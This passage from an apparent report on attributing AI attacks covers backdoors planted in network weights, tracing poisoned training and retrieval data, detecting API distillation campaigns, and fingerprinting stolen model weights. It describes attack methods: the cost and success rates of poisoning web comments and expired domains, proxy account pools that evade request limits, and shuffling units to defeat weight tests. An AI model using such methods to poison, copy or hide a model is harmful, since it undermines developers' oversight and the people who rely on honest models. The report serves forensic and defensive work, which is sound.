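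*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof also applies only to networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights come from a known random distribution. Large language models have many layers, and training shapes their weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to many layers and to testers with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, no test beats guessing by more than roughly √(m/n). But the first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Another extension covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

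Using a backdoor can also expose it. In the cosine model, inputs are always altered by adding the same secret vector s, so an investigator who obtains one original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover s. Honest random directions would almost never all line up with a single vector in this way, so finding s would be strong evidence that whoever drew the random numbers tampered with them. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their own backdoor for a similar purpose, to prove who trained a model. The signature version reveals less, because seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

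### From behaviour to document

In 2022, Shan and co-authors introduced Poison Forensics, a method for finding the training data responsible for a model's misbehavior. It starts from an input that the deployed model got wrong. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes the method as repeatedly clustering and pruning the training data. The investigator groups the examples, discards those the error doesn't depend on, and divides the rest again until only the examples likely to be responsible remain. On image and malware classifiers, Shan and co-authors reported that more than 98% of the examples they flagged were poisoned and that they found almost 97% of the poisoned examples.

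These classifiers learn from far less data than a language model does, so the rates may not hold for language models. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* found that Poison Forensics, and a rival method that estimates how much each training example influenced an error, both do worse when the training data is unbalanced. The cleanest way to confirm the result would be to train the model again without the suspect documents, but for a large model this means repeating a run that took months. Fine-tuning a small model on the suspect documents alone is faster, but could wrongly clear them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a model trained only on poisoned examples hardly picked up the hidden behaviour, which emerged when clean examples were mixed in.

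Tracing poisoned data is easier when a chatbot looks up documents as it answers (retrieval-augmented generation), because the system can record which documents it retrieved, giving the investigator a short list to start with. These systems are also easy to attack. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which five malicious documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces RAGForensics, a method that retrieves the top documents for the affected question, identifies those responsible for the wrong answer, and repeats the search until no poisoned text remains among the top results. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) looks for the same planted answer recurring across several documents.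 Its detection rate drops when fewer of the five retrieved documents are poisoned, and the case of a single poisoned document remains unsolved.

Some systems can trace poison to a contributor as well as to a piece of data. In federated learning, many participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model on their own computers and send their corrections to a central server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* proposes that the server store these corrections at intervals so it can later work out which participants caused an error. *UTrace* (2024) aims to trace poisoning in collaborative training that keeps the participants' data private. Even when tracing succeeds, a hospital that sent poisoned corrections may itself have been hacked.

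### From document to author

Web text doesn't come with a list of contributors, so the person who poisoned it may be known only because he claims responsibility. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed malicious text in public code repositories. They say the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders can't confirm that his text caused the weakness.

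An attacker can stay hidden by publishing under someone else's name, for example by buying an expired domain. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. When the registration of a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put up new content, which later downloads will include. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* repeats an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public image dataset, for about $60. The list would still show the original site's address. An investigator could look up who bought the domain, but a buyer can use a false name or go through a reseller.

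Attackers can also add text to pages that belong to others. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, which are spread over far more sites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated an attack by replacing real comments with planted text in the archived copies. About 72% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of a public training dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives

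0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

so about one attempt in 750 would end up in the training data. To plant 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated software. They posted nothing on real websites, where protection against bots might have stopped them. On test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their sample, a script could post under the default settings without logging in. An investigator tracing such an attack would have to approach the owners of many unrelated sites, each holding at most an internet address and a time.

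Copying also breaks the link between a document and its author. People quote posts, and websites republish articles, so the version in the training set may come from someone who never saw the original or didn't know what it was for. Sometimes the developer makes the copy, by having a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish-like poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Unless the developer has recorded which page each paraphrase came from, an investigator can't trace a planted claim beyond the developer's own files. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing dated snapshots of the web to flag pages where new comments have appeared, and the same comparison could show an investigator which copy came first.

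Even when a document's author is known, they may not have meant to poison a model. Some documents make the intent clear, since nobody writes a trigger followed by 900 random tokens for human readers, but others look ordinary. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated the hidden rule in plain prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix, and worked far better than mock conversations with a chatbot. Graf and colleagues planted comments that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining on data containing 0.1% poison, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. A model could pick up a preference that small from satisfied customers' comments or a normal advertising campaign.

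The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, is the hardest real example. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in 2024 and linked it to a web company in Crimea. Investigators therefore have a better idea of who is responsible than they do in most poisoning cases, but they disagree about whether the operators are trying to influence AI models or people.

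The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, argued in 2025 that the sites may be meant for crawlers, because they publish millions of articles a year but are awkward to use and attract few readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. In a study published the same year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues found disinformation in only about 5% of answers. They argued that chatbots cite the network mainly on subjects that better sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches the web could also have found the articles while answering, rather than in its training data.

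The volume of articles doesn't prove that the operators meant to poison AI models either. An operator who wanted to fill search results, or to impress a sponsor with output, would also copy as much text as possible onto as many sites as possible. The evidence supports an accusation of spreading propaganda, but to accuse the operators of poisoning AI models, a government would need evidence of intent, such as internal messages or instructions from a sponsor, which it would have to get from informants or intercepted communications.

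## Extraction through an API and legitimate traffic

When a rival copies a model through its API, the owner has to judge from the traffic whether the sender is training a competing model on the answers or just using them. The copying leaves the original model undamaged, and there is often no break-in to investigate.

### From answers to training data

The usual method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" by training on its outputs. Developers distil their own large models to make cheaper versions for customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which is done without the owner's permission.

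Suppose a laboratory wants its model to get better at analysing sales data. It could proceed in five steps.

1. It writes some questions by hand and has a model generate thousands of variations, with different products, file formats and levels of difficulty.
2. It sends each question to the teacher through the API and saves the answer.
3. It discards poor answers, for instance by running any code they contain or by asking a model to grade them.
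4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers the loss

   L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, and p_θ is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Whoever is training the student then tests it and asks the teacher more questions of the kind the student still gets wrong.

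Only the second step has to involve the owner's computers. The owner sees a question about sales figures but not the fine-tuning, which happens on the laboratory's own computers.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), rivals also have its Claude models write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good results. The Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so it could use the grades as rewards. A school that uses Claude to mark essays would send similar requests.

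Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with a prompt similar to ones it had seen many times. The prompt tells Claude to act as "an expert data analyst" and asks for insights "grounded in real data", along with complete reasoning. A retailer's finance team could use the same instruction to analyze its monthly figures, and Anthropic says the prompt may look harmless on its own. The prompt became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

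### Few requests per account

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so laboratories there usually reach it through a proxy network, a reseller's pool of accounts that passes on requests and hides who sent them. A large pool lets each account send very few requests.

In the February disclosure, Anthropic linked exchanges, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese companies: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account over an unstated period.

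In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators it described as affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, gives the figures: 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, a period of 45 days. The daily average per account was therefore

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26

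A person could type that many questions in a working day.

OpenAI found a campaign against its own models that began in July 2026. It peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That is at most four requests per user on average over the two days. OpenAI later found related activity across more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

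Anthropic's third disclosure, in September, covered seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains enough detail to calculate the same average for several more cases.

| Activity | Days | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 45 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 1 | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
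| Zhipu, June | 10 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 20 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July peak | 2 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | At most 2 |

The averages are approximate because many of the counts are minimums. The average for Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, is also calculated as if all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts.

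Averages also hide heavy users. Alibaba's campaign in the spring produced 640,000 exchanges a day. If 24,000 of the accounts sent only five a day each, the other 1,000 would have had to send 520 each. Account turnover can also make the average daily rate look too low. If Anthropic banned an account after a week, its 1,152 exchanges would have averaged 165 a day. On the peak day, the average account sent a request about every 100 seconds for 24 hours, which no one does by hand.

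Even so, a limit on requests per account wouldn't separate distillers from customers. A coding agent sends a new request after almost every step, so a programmer using one can produce hundreds in an afternoon. A distiller can stay under any limit by spreading requests across more accounts.

The July requests to OpenAI were instead suspicious because they fitted a pattern for extracting reasoning, the intermediate steps that its models work through and hide from users. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted this pattern, and the same users may have sent many others. Customers rarely need hidden reasoning, so four attempts to obtain it are stronger evidence against a user than 26 questions about sales figures.

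### Signs of coordination

Comparing accounts can reveal links that a provider would miss by examining each one alone. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent traffic at coordinated times, as if a central system were spreading the load. Moonshot's were harder to connect because the company used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes.

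Three US security agencies published a longer list of signs in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, individual subscriptions with the throughput of a large business, and unusual ratios of usage to subscriptions. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the advisory also lists continuous use without the idle periods of a human day and sudden changes in identifying metadata. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also point to similar registration details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of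 queries on a single topic.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A company may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card. A firm that moves an existing product to a new provider will reach its full allowance on the first day. The signs also tend to occur together for innocent reasons, so a provider can't treat them as independent clues. For example, a business that runs automated jobs overnight through 200 accounts would show shared payments, synchronised timing and round-the-clock use.

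Repeated wording is stronger evidence of extraction when the requests also cover a narrow subject and the sender has no apparent use for the answers. But thousands of unrelated accounts may share long stretches of text simply because they use the same popular coding tool, which sends its standard instructions with each request.

Signs like these can show that one operator controls many accounts, and a false identity or a stolen credit card can show fraud, but neither proves that anyone is training a model. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that at the volume of Alibaba's spring campaign "the goal was clearly replication". His inference is plausible, but a large reseller could generate the same volume by serving ordinary users.

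Some requests give firmer evidence of purpose because a retailer with questions about its sales would have no reason to make them. In several of the September cases, Anthropic found that laboratories had used Claude to build the training system as well as to supply its data. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu had Claude clean up the reasoning Zhipu had collected and score training data.

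### Evidence that names a laboratory

After linking the accounts, the provider still has to find out who is behind them. Anthropic says it attributed each of the three February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic used metadata to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. Of the six questions an attribution has to answer, such a match mainly helps establish who did it. It doesn't settle on whose behalf they acted, because an employee could have been experimenting alone. But a private experiment is an unlikely explanation for the 3.4 million exchanges in Moonshot's campaign, which ran through hundreds of accounts.

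Anthropic attributed the MiniMax campaign using metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch alone is weak evidence of distillation, since a reseller whose customers want the newest model would react just as fast. Timing is more useful as support for an attribution based on other evidence, as with the lunch breaks of the Chinese officers indicted in 2014.

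Anthropic published its conclusions and the types of evidence behind them, but not the metadata, so outsiders can't check whether a profile match rests on a full name and employer or on something vaguer. Anthropic has a reason to withhold the metadata, because a laboratory that learned which detail exposed it would remove that detail next time. Proxy services already strip some identifying information automatically, and the US agencies list such stripping among the techniques they observed.

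OpenAI was more cautious about the July campaign. Its September account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators came from a single actor, and attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, as The Tribune reports. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many users belonged to that cluster, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded.

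Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons". His article describes the individuals as working on behalf of Moonshot, a stronger claim than OpenAI's "associated with". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of ordering the campaign, when it had accused people connected to the company.

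The US agencies also judged that the Chinese government likely knew about such campaigns, and China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

### Real customers inside the suspicious traffic

Proxy networks make it hard to tell which requests belong to a distillation campaign. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Uren lists professors, students, software developers and hobbyists among the buyers in this grey market, where access to Claude can cost 70 to 90% less than the official price. Sellers keep prices low partly by collecting free sign-up credits in bulk and splitting one subscription among several people. Even a network that served only students would therefore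 run coordinated, fraudulent accounts under false identities, exhaust its subscriptions and operate day and night.

A single account can carry mixed traffic. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts until Anthropic banned it, then moved to a second pool in which some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which overlaps with the period covered by its June letter. The accuracy of that total depends on how well Anthropic separated the laboratories' requests within the shared pool, and Anthropic doesn't explain its method.

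Some accounts in these pools are genuine, because proxy services also use stolen passwords and API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. When an account has been hijacked this way, the registered customer, the payment history and much of the traffic are legitimate, and the customer may need as much help as the provider.

A laboratory can also collect answers to questions that real people ask. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and showed those users Claude's answers. One user was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company building an internal system. Forwarding alone would have deceived Moonshot's customers by selling them a rival's model under its own name. But according to Anthropic, Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and built a system to turn them into training data, which makes the same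 traffic a case of extraction.

Anthropic says MiniMax also set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to harvest exchanges. The choice of models also has a commercial explanation, since customers can already get Chinese models cheaply and will pay a reseller for the ones they can't buy directly. Proof that MiniMax trained on the reseller's logs would confirm Anthropic's inference, but Anthropic doesn't say it has any.

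Copying is hardest to detect when the laboratory sends the provider no requests. Some resellers save the conversations that pass through them and sell the logs, usually without the users' knowledge. Anthropic reports that SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from such resellers. Because the original users had no part in the copying, nothing about their requests could have revealed it. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found out, though SenseTime's use of Claude to write its pipeline is a likely source. If a laboratory didn't expose itself in this way, a provider would need the reseller's sales records, a witness or evidence from tests on the finished model.

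Academic work can resemble distillation for a different reason. To measure a model's ability, researchers send it thousands of similar questions on one subject and save every answer, as a distiller would. In a February memo to US lawmakers, OpenAI complained that Chinese companies and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Answers that a university collects for a paper can also be useful for training.

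A few of the earliest suspicious requests in the July traffic at OpenAI may have come from researchers. Tom's Hardware reports that an independent team was testing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models for a related weakness in early July, the same week that OpenAI says the activity began. The team reported its findings to the companies. It could hardly account for thousands of users later in the month.

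Automated coding poses the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic says Xiaomi saved conversations and coding sessions from users of its own models and replayed them to Claude. Many of those requests would have contained a real programmer's code and bug. A provider would have to notice that the sessions arrived through hundreds of proxy accounts and that nobody acted on the answers to tell the replay from the original work.

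### Who pays for false alarms

Neither of Anthropic's two public disclosures includes a false-positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts that its detection wrongly flags. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Readers can't tell from that figure how many of the accounts belonged to honest customers.

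Even a low false-positive rate could matter because honest accounts far outnumber distillers' accounts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those. If the detector also flags 0.1% of honest accounts, it will flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 9,975 honest ones, so about 31% of the flagged accounts will be honest. If it flags 1% of honest accounts, that share rises to about 82%. The provider can reduce these errors by requiring several signs before it acts, but it will then miss more distillers.

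The harm from an error depends on the response. A customer who loses an account by mistake at least knows about it and can complain. Anthropic also asks the holders of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. An honest customer can usually pass this check, but a distiller may pass it too. Uren describes agents who travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for verification.

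Secret countermeasures are harder to contest. The US agencies suggest that providers give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, answers in varying styles or a weaker model, without telling them. Announcing the change would help a distiller get around it. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but SecureWorld points out that a provider would first have to recognise them, and could mistake a large business or a benchmarking project for a distiller. An evaluator who unknowingly tested a weakened model would publish scores that were too low. When the suspect is a company like Moonshot that forwards its customers' questions, those customers get the worse answers.

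Providers also lose business when they make checks stricter. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because operators most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra checks also apply to honest students, researchers and founders.

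### Defences that don't require a culprit

Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for copying, regardless of who is asking. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, focuses on hidden reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to refuse attempts to extract it, screens requests and outputs with classifiers, and restricts how reasoning can move through the API. It still investigates networks of accounts and shares indicators of attack with other providers.

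OpenAI measured the effect with automated attackers that adapted to the models' responses. Their attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra under its first set of safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports. The figures combine results from six attacking models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

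The fall is large, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and human operators may find methods its automated attackers didn't try. Even a small success rate can yield a lot of data at the scale of the campaigns Anthropic described. At 0.2%, a million attempts would succeed about 2,000 times, although most of the failures would give the provider another chance to notice the campaign.

The test also measured only the theft of reasoning, and a rival can learn from visible answers alone. OpenAI compared two copies of a student model, one trained on a teacher model's exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the first student usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, it led only when both used the most computing power tested, and the second student did better with less, as OKDIARIO reports.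 Hiding the reasoning seems to remove some of the benefit of distillation, but a laboratory that buys old conversations from a reseller can still train on the visible answers.

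## Stolen weights and models that merely look alike

A rival copying a model through its API has to keep sending requests to the owner's computers. Someone who steals the weights needs those computers only once, for the transfer, and can then run the model anywhere. The owner's model keeps working in both cases, but running the stolen weights produces no traffic for the owner to examine.

The transfer may not be large either. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, can cut that to about 35 gigabytes, small enough for a cheap memory stick. An owner who misses the transfer may not learn of the theft until someone releases a suspiciously similar model, and may never learn of it if the thief is an intelligence service that keeps the model for its own use.

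Public reports therefore don't reliably show how often weights are stolen, and some incidents that sound like weight theft are not. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left draft documents about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. Anthropic said the material did not involve its AI systems. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor. Such access gives an intruder the model's answers but not its weights.

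Because detection is uncertain, prevention gets a lot of attention. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank the most important work in the field. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights came eighth.

### Four explanations for a resemblance

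Suppose a company releases a model that makes the same mistakes as a rival's and favours the same phrases. The company may have copied the rival's weights and renamed the model. It may have modified a copy, for instance by fine-tuning or pruning, which removes parts of the network. It may have trained its own model on the rival's outputs. Or the two companies may have independently trained similar designs on much the same web text.

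An exact copy of a model's weights is easy to recognise if the owner can get the suspect file, because the numbers are identical. A modified copy usually keeps traces of the original pattern, even though most of the numbers have changed. A model trained on the original's outputs normally has no such traces, and nor does an independently trained model, because each started from its own random weights.

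Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, use "homology" for shared descent of the weights and "homogeneity" for similar outputs. They cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. Similar answers are therefore weak evidence that weights were stolen. Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence, but it would not reveal that a company had trained its model on a rival's answers. It would also show a match between two companies' models if both had been legitimately built on the same published model.

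### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose order is arbitrary. If an engineer swaps unit 5 with unit 900 and moves their connections too, the model gives the same answers. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in another that started from different random weights. Unit 5 in a fine-tuned copy, however, still resembles unit 5 in the original.

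Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. They measure how similar two models are, then shuffle one model's units at random and measure again. Leaving ties aside, after T shuffles the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

The p-value is the chance that independently trained models would match this closely. With 99 shuffles it can't fall below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also built a faster version of the test. It pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether paired units are in the same position in both models. For related models, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent.

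The researchers also trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights. The fast tests gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.82, so shared data and architecture did not cause a false alarm.

A thief can defeat these tests by shuffling the units of the stolen copy. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that uses two weight matrices in each layer whose units must be in the same order for the model to work. The test pairs up the two models' units twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. There is no proof that this test's p-values are exact, though they were as expected on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

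Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, starts with the embeddings, the list of numbers that represents each token. It finds the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's, then measures how close that rotation is to a simple reordering. With d numbers per token and an agreement score t, which reaches d for a perfect match, the estimated p-value is

p = d! · exp(−t² / 2)

For d = 4,096, the formula gives a value below 1 only when t exceeds about 245, or 6% of a perfect match. At 10%, p is around 10^−23,400. A p-value that small rules out coincidence, but the two models may still have an innocent connection. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related even if they only started from the same random weights. A match also doesn't show which model came first.

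An owner can run these tests on a rival's published model without sharing its own weights. If the rival offers its model only through an API, the owner has to work from the outputs.

### Activations and outputs

Some fingerprints come from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. REEF compares the activations of two models on the same texts. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes a single word in a prompt to create a conflict in meaning, then records how the model's attention shifts between words. In its tests, models from different sources formed separate groups.

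The choice of inputs can produce false matches. *SELF* (2025) found that REEF gave severe false positives on some datasets. It also describes an attack on HuRef, a fingerprint that combines weights with the embeddings of chosen tokens. By selecting the tokens, an attacker could make Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look like a relative of Meta's Llama 2-7B and so support a false claim of ownership. A match is therefore not convincing evidence if the accuser chose the inputs after seeing both models.

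*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) introduces LLMPrint, which uses specially constructed prompts to identify a model's descendants through an API. Simply comparing outputs works less well. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta derived from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did.

Rare knowledge can reveal more about a model's origin than style does. Zhang and Goldstein describe how questions about ancient Chinese oracle bone inscriptions helped connect a model called Llama3-V to another called MiniCPM. Few models could answer such questions, but a model trained on MiniCPM's outputs could have learned the answers without anyone copying MiniCPM's weights.

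### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that the owner plants on purpose. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists before each token, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. If each list holds half the vocabulary, an unwatermarked text of 400 tokens should contain about 200 from the favoured list, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 260 would be six standard deviations higher, which happens by chance in about one in a billion such texts.

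This mark identifies text rather than weights. The software running the model adds it as the model writes, so a thief who takes only the weights can run them without it. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) adds that fine-tuning and paraphrasing can erase such marks, and that a forger can imitate one to frame an innocent company.

To trace stolen weights, the owner has to mark the weights themselves. It can train the model to answer a secret prompt with a secret phrase, which is in effect a harmless backdoor. If a suspect model gives the same answer and the phrase has never left the company, an innocent explanation is unlikely, but further training may remove the response.

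| Test | Access to the suspect model | Reported result | Further training, compression and tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit positions (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Identified all 69 related pairs among 210 | Survived 750 billion tokens of further training; shuffling units defeats it |
| Paired matrices (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | Near-zero values for every related pair tested | Survived shuffling, pruning and the retraining of single layers |
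| MDIR (Zhang and Goldstein) | Weights | Found 100% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate | Survived trillions of further tokens; some disguises may still work |
| REEF, as tested by Zhang and Goldstein | Weights, to run the model and read its activations | Found 63.4% at the same rate | Tolerates pruning; results depend on the inputs |
| LLMPrint on Llama 3 8B | Outputs only | Found 94.4% of further-trained versions and 83.3% of quantised ones, with no false positives | Quantisation hides more copies than further training |
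| Text watermark | Outputs only | Error rate depends on the length of the text | Fine-tuning or paraphrasing can erase it |

Most of these figures come from models whose developers hadn't tried to hide their origin, so they may overstate how well the tests would work against a thief who did.

### Pangu and Qwen

The most prominent accusation based on weights concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Huawei published on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted Yoon and colleagues' paper on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B by "upcycling", which means copying parts of a finished model into a mixture-of-experts model, one that has many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. The accusation was that Huawei had used Qwen without credit and falsely claimed to have trained Pangu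 from scratch. Nobody accused Huawei of stealing Qwen's weights, because Alibaba had already published them.

Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they vary, in four types of matrix from each layer's attention component, which lets a model relate words to one another. This gave one number per layer for each type, and they compared the sequences from Pangu with those from Qwen. The correlations for the four types were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. An openly upcycled model from the Qwen series also kept a pattern similar to its parent's.

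Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Pangu's code. Huawei replied that it follows open-source licences and labels the code it reuses (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). The notice is equally consistent with the accusation and with Huawei's account, because a developer can reuse the software that runs a model without reusing its weights.

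Commenters on Chinese developer forums objected that standard deviations are too crude to show descent. The measure reduces millions of weights to one number, and models of this size have only a few dozen layers, so the sequences being compared are short. Two short sequences can correlate strongly just because both rise with depth. Yoon and colleagues reported correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and gave no false-positive rate. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be about 48%. This risk matters less if HonestAGI suspected Pangu before it compared the models.

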